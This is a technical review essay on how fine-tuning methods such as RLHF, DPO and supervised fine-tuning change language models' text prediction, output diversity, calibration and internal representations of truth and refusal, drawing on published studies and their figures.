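When a language model adds a token to a text, the only uncertainty is about what the model will write later. Suppose a model begins an answer with "There are three main differences", and then lists three differences 50% of the time, two 30% of the time and four 20% of the time. Half of its answers contradict their first sentence. A model that reliably lists three can use that opening without contradicting itself.

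The certainty that keeps an agent's answer coherent would make it a poor predictor of what other people write. If half of human authors list three differences, a quarter list two and a quarter list four, a predictor that matches those proportions has a perplexity of 2.8 for the number of differences. One that gives "three" 98% and the others 1% each has a perplexity of 10.1.

The problem is worse in long texts, because a base model has more chances to write something incoherent and then continues from its own mistakes. The risk is lower when the model stays on familiar passages.

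But the argument assumes that a model must use the same probabilities for its own text and for everyone else's. A network could give "three" 98% when writing as an assistant and 50% when predicting an article, provided that it can distinguish the two. The RLHF models did something like this, since their extreme certainty was largely confined to their own writing. It is therefore hard to attribute their poor predictions of human text to this certainty. They may instead have lost some of their ability to predict human text because nothing in their later training rewarded keeping it.

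Li and colleagues say that a trade-off is unavoidable "under fixed capacity". This is plausible, since a network that has to do two tasks has less capacity for each. But the argument doesn't establish how much performance is lost, and the loss should shrink as networks grow.

### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

If forgetting is the cause, the training method should matter. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning as ways to teach a model the same new skill. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and programming. The reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare models that had learned the new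 skill equally well.

The models trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task and kept nearly all of their old scores. Those trained by supervised fine-tuning also improved at the new task, but their old scores fell substantially, especially in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its starting distribution. They used a small network that labels handwritten digits, and counted a label as correct if it was even for an even digit or odd for an odd one. Suppose that the network, shown a 4, initially gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.2 and the odd digits 0.2 in total. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, which ideally leads to 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". This is the starting distribution conditioned on being correct, which rejection sampling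 would also produce. Supervised fine-tuning on labels that call every even digit "0" would be just as accurate but would move the network much further.

The small network had also learned to recognise clothes, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of that it forgot. A curve based only on the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for both training methods. For the language models, the figure was 71%. When the researchers chose supervised labels as close as possible to the small network's existing predictions, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore protects old knowledge only because it learns from the model's own samples, which tends to keep the model close to where it started.

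These results are evidence against blaming reinforcement learning itself for the losses measured in 2024, but they don't show that those measurements were wrong. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct had already gone through post-training, so the comparison left out any losses from that earlier stage. The benchmarks also tested skills, not perplexity. A model can keep its score on a multiple-choice test while its probabilities for ordinary text get worse, because the score depends only on whether the model ranks the right option first.

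### Do newer models repeat the result?

Developers now use longer and more varied post-training than they did for Llama 2 and the first OLMo, but it still makes models worse at predicting text. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured how well models could compress a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, which depends directly on the log loss. Post-training made the models they compared worse at compression, and recent recipes reduced it more than older ones.

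Yuan and colleagues' clearest case is Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters. Its compression score fell from 0.176 to 0.160 after post-training. By the score's formula, its perplexity rose from about 6.1 to about 9.2. They attribute such large losses to more advanced reinforcement learning, but the tuned models also differ from their base models in other ways.

Seed-OSS also has two base versions, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without. Their scores are almost identical, 0.17628 with the data and 0.17633 without it. A model can evidently learn from instructions without getting worse at predicting ordinary text, as long as it also trains on ordinary text.

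An average over many texts can hide gains as well as losses. *BehaviorBox* searched for the kinds of text on which Llama 2 7B and its chat version differed most, and found 26. The chat version predicted 17 of them better, including many features of narrative style, even though its overall perplexity was much higher. The base model was better at predicting source attributions and archive formatting, among other things.

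Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, tested 28 models on short stories, including ones from *The New Yorker*. At each point in a story, the model wrote its own next sentence, and Sui compared its log loss on that sentence with its log loss on the author's. These are the typical ratios for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
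|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 3.28 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

The ratio rose in most families, but not in Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small 24B, so the size of the effect depends on the fine-tuning recipe. It also depends on model size. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning raised the ratio by 38% at 7 billion parameters but by only 8% at 32 billion, as we would expect if limited capacity were part of the problem. However, Seed-OSS still got much worse at predicting text, even though it is larger than both OLMo 2 models.

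A higher ratio can mean that the author's sentences have become more surprising to the model or that the model's own have become less so, and Sui's measure doesn't separate the two. If a predictor matched these authors perfectly, their sentences would, on average, be no more surprising to it than its own. The base models' ratios above 2 therefore suggest that these models are poorly calibrated on professional fiction even before tuning.

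### Loss of variety in current models

Recent studies have also repeated the finding that tuned models concentrate their probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among as it writes. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. Tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of an answer, the difference could be as large as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one.

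But when Yang and colleagues started a base model's answer with a few words typical of an assistant, such as "Sure", its branching factor also fell sharply. The base model had already learned that such text is predictable. A good predictor should be confident when an author is predictable, so concentration in an assistant's answers doesn't by itself conflict with accurate prediction.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the stages of training Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published the model after each one. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, across 15 tasks. The Think version learns to reason before it answers, the Instruct version answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. DPO, or direct preference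 optimization, trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, and the data mattered as well as the method. Think was trained on reasoning from just two other models. Instruct started from the version of Think produced by supervised fine-tuning, and training on more varied sources restored some of the lost variety.

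RL-Zero kept its diversity partly because it changed less. On school mathematics, its variants got 49% to 61% of answers right on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Its rewards also came from tasks such as mathematics and code, so its results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning on human preferences. Reinforcement learning can still greatly reduce a model's diversity on particular tasks, as in the Instruct version, where it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics.

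Some of the lost variety was mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, but on one programming test only 38% did. Losing wrong answers does an assistant no harm, but it makes a model worse at predicting what people write. To predict students' exam answers, for example, a model has to give their mistakes their real probability.

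The newer models also differ from those of 2024 in how they repeat themselves. In creative writing, the Think version used more varied wording than the base model, but its stories were more alike in meaning. Counting shared phrases, as Li and colleagues did, could miss this kind of repetition.

### Is the trade-off necessary?

The evidence so far is mostly about particular post-training methods. Developers choose these methods to produce good assistants and rarely reward models for predicting other people's text. If they did, models might lose less of their ability to predict it. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports a form of post-training designed to make a model's answers match a target distribution. If 70% of some group would answer "yes", for example, the model should answer "yes" 70% of the time. Ordinary post-training made models worse at this, but the new method made them better than the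 pretrained models they started from. This shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to damage the match between probabilities and frequencies, though not that the resulting model would be a good agent.

Agents that learn to predict their environment give more direct evidence about acting. In the experiments on household tasks and customer service described earlier, training a model to predict the results of actions also made it act more successfully. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes recent methods that add prediction to an agent's training, all intended to improve its actions by improving its predictions. But predicting what a website will do after a click is a much narrower skill than predicting text of any kind, and an agent could improve at one while getting worse at the other.

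None of these studies shows a strict trade-off, in which no training method could produce a model that acts as well as current assistants and predicts text as well as its base model. The exceptions among Sui's models, and the instruction data that did no harm in Seed-OSS, make it more likely that much of the loss is avoidable. Li and colleagues' argument may still explain why the loss keeps appearing, since narrowing its output is an easy way for a model to write long, coherent answers.

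Developers can already keep the original predictor by fine-tuning a copy of the base model, which leaves the original weights unchanged, though using both means running a second model. Li and colleagues suggest a system that switches between the base model and the tuned agent, and uses the base model as a simulator to help the agent decide. Outsiders often can't do this because they don't have the base model. OpenAI, for example, released the tuned gpt-oss models without their base versions, so nobody outside the company can use the base models or measure how much worse fine-tuning made them at predicting text.

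## Does alignment have to cost calibration?

A model that has become worse at predicting other people's text could still give reliable odds that its own answers are right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups that each cover ten percentage points. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

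$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is one group and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 more with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

A model can get a low ECE without telling its good answers from its bad ones, like the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. The model in this example was right 130 times out of 200, so claiming 65% every time would have given it an ECE of zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and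 0 for a wrong one. The original claims have a Brier score of 0.245, and claiming 65% throughout gives 0.2275. Claiming 70% for the first hundred and 60% for the rest gives 0.225, the lowest of the three.

### Three things called calibration

People use "calibration" to mean three things. The first is whether a model's token probabilities match how often each token comes next in text like its training data. The second is whether its probabilities for whole answers match how often those answers are true. The third is whether the confidence it states in words, such as "I am 80% sure", matches how often it is right. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

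Pretraining directly rewards a model only for matching the text. If a model gives its top continuation a probability of 70% in cases where the text continues that way only 60% of the time, lowering the probability would reduce its log loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that such an easy improvement is unlikely to remain after pretraining. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that training makes all the easy adjustments, and support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

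A good predictor of what people write gives popular myths a high probability. TruthfulQA tests models for this problem with questions that have tempting wrong answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* web page, the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5, but the version trained with RLHF did much better. RLHF can therefore make a model's answers more truthful where the text it learned from is misleading.

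Base models can still be well calibrated about the truth if the prompt suggests a document whose answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues put five answered questions before each test question and drew 50 answers from the model. They grouped answers with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the confidence was 70%. They ran more than 650 such experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including the smallest.

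The theory assumes that the test questions resemble some part of the training text, presumably one where correct answers follow the questions, so it does not guarantee calibration on questions about popular myths or unfamiliar subjects.

Stated confidence is a separate matter because the model writes the number as text. The LessWrong post *Are language models good at making predictions* describes a test in which GPT-4 gave probabilities for future events. Events it gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time. One commenter on the post observed that if people usually round probabilities to the nearest 10% when writing them down, a base model would too. It would be predicting the number an author would write, which may differ from the odds implied by its own answers.

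### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and examples in the prompt, but it was sensitive to wording and got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

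The RLHF versions looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on several tests. Temperature scaling divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a constant and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a temperature of 2.5, probabilities of 95% and 5% become 76% and 24%. The order of the options stays the same, so RLHF seemed to have exaggerated the differences between their probabilities without damaging the information in them.

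OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 became less calibrated after RLHF. The same year, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's probabilities. It also tested a workaround on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2: asking the models to state their confidence. Combined with temperature scaling, this often cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half compared with using the models' probabilities.

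Stated confidence looks much less reliable in a recent test of open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a collection of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They read the probability of each letter from the model, and separately asked it for a percentage for each option in turn. These are the ECEs, with the tuned models used in their normal chat format:

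| Model | Letter probabilities, base | Letter probabilities, tuned | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

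The stated percentages look so bad partly because the test scores all four options. A model that assigned 100% to every option would have an ECE of 0.75, and some tuned models come close to that.

Fine-tuning made every model worse on both measures, but the base models' stated percentages were already poor. A developer who uses a base model therefore keeps its well-calibrated letter probabilities, but can't obtain them by asking the model how sure it is. The damage to letter probabilities ranged from 0.05 in Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 in Gemma 3 4B, so the fine-tuning recipe must matter.

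Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the chat format caused the rise in calibration error by giving the tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models. Most of the rise remained. On average, tuning added 13 percentage points to the ECE of the letter probabilities, and the chat format added a little under 3.

The format mattered more when a model judged an answer. Models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own reply than in the same answer presented in the user's message, depending on how they expressed confidence. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the ECE by 10 to 26 points without retraining. Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from presenting the answer as the model's own, and a developer can avoid that part by changing the prompt.

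Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which stage of fine-tuning harms calibration. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. Their theory predicts this, because supervised fine-tuning uses the log loss and DPO does not. The comparison covers only one family of models, but Olmo 3 7B lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that calibration and variety can disappear at different stages.

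### Preference collapse and a repair

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the overconfidence to what it calls preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, training on preferences tends to give A well over 70% of their combined probability, as happens at the RLHF optimum when the KL penalty is weak. The paper argues that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

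They repaired calibration by further fine-tuning four models, one aligned with RLHF and three with DPO, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the log loss on the correct letter. On new questions from the same collections, the ECE fell from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, and accuracy rose slightly. The fine-tuned models also stayed competitive with the originals when another language model judged their answers to ordinary requests.

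The advantage over simpler methods was less consistent on a test that the training hadn't covered. Temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE for two of the four models and a much higher one for the other two. Xiao and colleagues also chose models with notably poor calibration and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B because it was already decently calibrated. Their repair has so far been shown to work only on multiple-choice questions.

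Xiao and colleagues also describe a regime in which higher accuracy rules out perfect calibration. Suppose that the most accurate model current methods could produce with an ECE of zero gets 60% of questions right. A less accurate model could then become perfectly calibrated without giving up any correct answers, but a more accurate one would have to drop to 60% or below. They think that heavier fine-tuning moves models into this regime. When they also trained the Llama model to predict the text of the questions, its accuracy rose from 62% to 83%. Its ECE was 9.0%, compared with 2.4% after the lighter repair, even though the training now included a penalty for calibration error.

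Xiao and colleagues define the threshold in a way that guarantees it exists, but they leave open where it lies for a given network. Accuracy and calibration don't conflict in themselves. If a program attached a confidence of 83% to every answer from a model that is right 83% of the time, the ECE would be zero and no answer would change. The heavier fine-tuning raised accuracy faster than it corrected the probabilities, but that may be a limitation of the method. Xiao and colleagues also trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, and it ended up guessing at random, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

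### Repairs that use the base model

If the base model is still available, a developer can recover some calibration by mixing its weights with those of the tuned model. In the simplest version, each weight of the merged model is

$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested this and related ways of mixing, none of which needs further training.

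Tuning worsened calibration in seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02 to 0.07 for the base models and 0.33 to 0.66 for the tuned versions, although accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from about 40% to over 90% after tuning.

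Merging recovered much of the loss, and some merged models were more accurate than both models they came from. On the science questions, the base Llama 3.1 8B model got 31.5% right and the tuned model got 29.1%. A merged model with λ = 0.7 got 33.0% right, and its ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. Accuracy gains were larger in bigger models, but Hu and colleagues cannot fully explain them.

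They also tested how well models predict the range of responses that people give, using a benchmark called SimBench. The best merged model scored 20.4, the tuned model 18.2 and the base model 7.7. This is evidence against the idea that base models are the best predictors of how likely people are to give each response. A base model may contain the right information but fail to use it when the prompt is a direct question.

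Merging requires access to both sets of weights, and it can weaken safety training. Hu and colleagues found that toxic output increased as they moved the merged model closer to the base model.

Other methods improve calibration without changing the model's weights. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) set a different temperature for each token, because RLHF distorts some predictions more than others. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the original model to correct the tuned model's confidence. Such a system takes its answers from the tuned model and some of its information about their reliability from the original model, so it is a modest version of the design Steiner had in mind.

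### Rewards for honest confidence

Commonly used rewards often discourage a model from expressing doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chat-assistant project. Plainly worded answers scored 4.029 on average, and answers with hedging words scored −1.855. By the usual formula for preferences, that gap corresponds to odds of about 360 to 1 in favour of the plain wording. Answers that expressed certainty fell between the two, at 0.818.

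A right-or-wrong reward has a different fault. It gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.60 whether it states 60% or 100% confidence, so training does not favor the accurate figure.

A squared-error penalty does give it a reason. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model claims a confidence of *q*, the average penalty is

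$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. When the true probability is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for claiming 60% and 0.40 for claiming 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this penalty from the right-or-wrong reward and call the method RLCR. If the model states the true chance $p$ that its answer is right, its average reward is $p-p(1-p)$, or $p^2$. It therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could give an answer certain to be wrong, claim 0% confidence and lose nothing.

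Replacing the squared error with the log loss would bring back the same loophole, because the log loss can outweigh the reward for being right. An answer given with an honest 60% confidence would score 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and trained it with a modified form of GRPO and no KL penalty. Their training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs, and they removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have to answer without enough evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions. They also built a system in which a second model, trained for the purpose, judged whether the first model's answers were right. These are the results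 for accuracy and the calibration of stated confidence:

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the ordinary reward had an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate, as it would if it claimed full confidence in every answer. Its ECE was still lower than the base model's, but only because more of its confident answers were right. On the other tests, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse.

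RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It did slightly better than the separate judge, although that system uses two large models. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model kept an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped this reasoning. But its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still high, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

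### Training forecasters

Forecasting is a harder case because the same situation can turn out in different ways. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to forecast biology experiments. The model gave a probability, from 1% to 99%, that disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a given measurement of the cell. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual result. The log reward is safe here because the model can't choose an outcome and ensure that it is wrong.

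On genes that were not in the training data, models trained with PPO and with RLOO, a related algorithm, had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of about 0.04. Training with GRPO on the same reward gave an ECE of 0.29. All the models were about equally accurate when the researchers counted only which outcome the model gave the higher probability.

The difference comes from a step in GRPO that divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Suppose the effect has an 80% chance of occurring, and the model tries forecasts of 80% and 90%. The 90% forecast scores 0.12 higher if the effect occurs and 0.69 lower if it doesn't. On average, the 80% forecast scores 0.04 higher, as it should. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. The 90% forecast then gets +1 four times out of five and −1 otherwise, so GRPO reinforces it even though it is overconfident.

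In a simulation with known probabilities, the division pushed the model to the highest available forecast whenever an event was more likely than not, and to the lowest whenever it was less likely. Removing the division fixed the problem in both the simulation and the biology task. A detail in the training algorithm can thus make a reward for honest forecasts fail, but a model-free algorithm without that detail learns to forecast well.

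### Is model-free training to blame?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration suffers because developers don't measure it. They checked the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a developer who wants a higher score has a reason to train models that always answer.

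This position paper reports no new experiments and presents its review as an illustration. Missing measurements alone can't show what caused the damage. But the argument fits the results of Damani and colleagues, who improved calibration by rewarding it.

Steiner's claim about calibration therefore seems right about the rewards in common use but wrong about model-free training in general. PPO produced calibrated forecasts even though the finished system consults no separate predictor, and RLCR produced a model whose stated confidence was better calibrated than that of the base model it started from. Keeping the base model doesn't guarantee calibration either. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason before answering school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples, so using that share as the model's confidence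 greatly understated how reliable the models were.

However, these rewards produce a narrower kind of calibration than Steiner wanted to preserve. If an event has a 60% chance, the best policy under a squared-error reward is to write "60%" every time. The stated number is correct, but the model puts all its token probability on that number, and sampling from it will not show the event happening in 60% of imagined futures. Sampling from a base model that predicts the event well would show this. To preserve that ability during reinforcement learning, a developer would need a reward that depends on the whole distribution of outputs or is derived from a target distribution.

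A reward for honest confidence also needs an outcome that somebody can check. Checking is easy for quiz questions and possible for laboratory experiments, but much harder for advice or events decades away. Pretraining scores the model's prediction of every token across a huge variety of text, which gives the base model a much broader starting point.

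## What does fine-tuning change inside the network?

Steiner described RLHF as cannibalising a world model to build an optimiser. If that is literally true, the structures that a base model uses to represent facts and kinds of text should be damaged or missing after fine-tuning. Less drastically, the tuned network may keep those structures but use them differently. When a developer publishes the weights from before and after fine-tuning, researchers can run the same text through both networks and compare their internal activations.

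A transformer processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which every layer reads and adds to. GPT-2 medium, a small model discussed later in this section, has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. If a model has detected that a sentence is false, its hidden states must contain that information before it can affect the next token.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

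Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's Instruct version and with a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only.

They first gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its hidden states. They did the same with a false statement that differed only in the city, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". Then they ran the false statement again but replaced one hidden state, at one layer and one token, with its counterpart from the true statement. The model had to label the statement TRUE or FALSE, and the score for that location was

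$$M=\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

If a patch raised the probability of TRUE from 10% to 80%, for example, *M* would go from −2.2 to 1.4. Repeating this for every layer and token, and averaging over many pairs of statements, shows where the relevant information matters.

The maps hardly changed with fine-tuning. On seven sets of statements, including comparisons of numbers and translations from Spanish, the correlation between the base model's map and each tuned model's map was 0.979 to 0.998. One set consisted of facts from the fine-tuning data. For Mistral 7B, the correlations were about 0.97 or more, except for one near zero. In that case, patching could not locate anything because the tuned model was so bad at the task that it gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements.

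These correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are. Du and colleagues set every score in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, and the Llama maps still differed by half of the full scale at some locations. Some of the agreement also comes from the task, because patching the city's name in an early layer does little more than swap one word for another, which would affect the output of any model that can answer the question. The maps show the route information takes through the network, but they can't show that the stored facts are unchanged.

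Patching between models is more informative. When the researchers copied hidden states from the base model into a tuned one, the tuned model almost always used them correctly. Copying from a tuned model into the base model often failed. The tuned networks had evidently kept the ability to use the old representations and developed new ones that the base model couldn't use. Under Steiner's picture, we would expect copying to fail in both directions.

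This is compatible with the finding that tuned models predict other people's text less accurately. Simple statements about cities and numbers are easy, and a model could still handle them after becoming somewhat worse at predicting how a journalist would finish a paragraph.

### Directions for truth and refusal

Hidden states often represent a property as a direction, so that moving along it makes the property stronger. The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. If hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the direction for truth would be (2, 0), and only the first number would matter. In general, if $h(s)$ is the hidden state for statement *s*, the direction is

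$$t=\operatorname{mean}_{s\ \text{true}}h(s)-\operatorname{mean}_{s\ \text{false}}h(s)$$

A probe then classifies a new statement by how far its hidden state lies along *t*. Du and colleagues found that the truth directions of the base and tuned Llama models were very similar, and that a probe made from the base model worked on the tuned one. These are the percentages of statements in the Instruct model that each probe classified correctly. Neither probe's training data included statements from the set it was tested on:

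| Statements about | Probe from the Instruct model | Probe from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 |

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To check whether the model uses the truth direction, the researchers added it to the hidden states or subtracted it, and looked at whether the model's answers changed. The base model's direction changed the Instruct model's answers about as effectively as the Instruct model's own direction did. At least for plain statements like these, the base model's representation of truth therefore survives fine-tuning and still affects behaviour.

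The direction for refusal differs between the base model and the Instruct model. This direction is the average difference between a model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, and adding it to the hidden states should make the model refuse requests it would normally answer. Adding the Instruct model's own direction made that model refuse all of the harmless requests in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. The two directions also had very little in common when compared directly.

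The base model refused 21% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, presumably because people refuse things in its training text. Its refusal direction worked much better on the version with supervised fine-tuning than on the other tuned model. With it, that version refused 85% of harmless requests. The two tuned models came from separate recipes, so the comparison can't show which stage of training caused the difference, or whether the later stages replaced the direction.

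Fine-tuning changed the representation of refusal more than the representation of truth. Representing whether a statement is true already helps a base model predict text, since true and false statements appear in different kinds of document. Developers train models specifically to refuse certain requests, so we would expect fine-tuning to add new structure for refusal.

Du and colleagues also investigated why fine-tuning changes a model's confidence. They examined entropy neurons, units in the last layer that have large weights but almost no effect on which token ranks first. These neurons scale all the scores up or down, much like a temperature setting. They were a plausible cause because adjusting a single temperature had largely repaired the calibration of Anthropic's early RLHF models. However, the base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so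 changes in those weights don't explain the difference in confidence. Because the test compared weights, it would miss a change in how active the neurons were.

### A capacity that training bypasses

Steiner left open whether RLHF makes a model forget slurs or only stop using them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) come close to answering this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium with DPO to avoid toxic language, then examined what had happened to the parts of the network that used to produce it.

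Much of the computation in a transformer takes place in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). A block's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here *x* is the hidden state that the block reads. Each neuron has a key $k_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the hidden state. The function σ keeps the activation $m_i$ close to zero unless *x* matches the key. Some of the values make particular words more likely, and Lee and colleagues found several that promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of these values from the hidden state lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

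DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. After the word "Holy", for instance, the tuned model's first choice was "cow" instead of a swear word. DPO barely changed any set of weights in the model, including the toxic values, but the toxic neurons became active less often. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers together shifted the hidden state away from the region that matched those neurons' keys.

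The adjustments worked indirectly because a switched-off neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation rather than zero. Most of the values moved opposite to the shift that the training needed, and the negative activations then reversed them.

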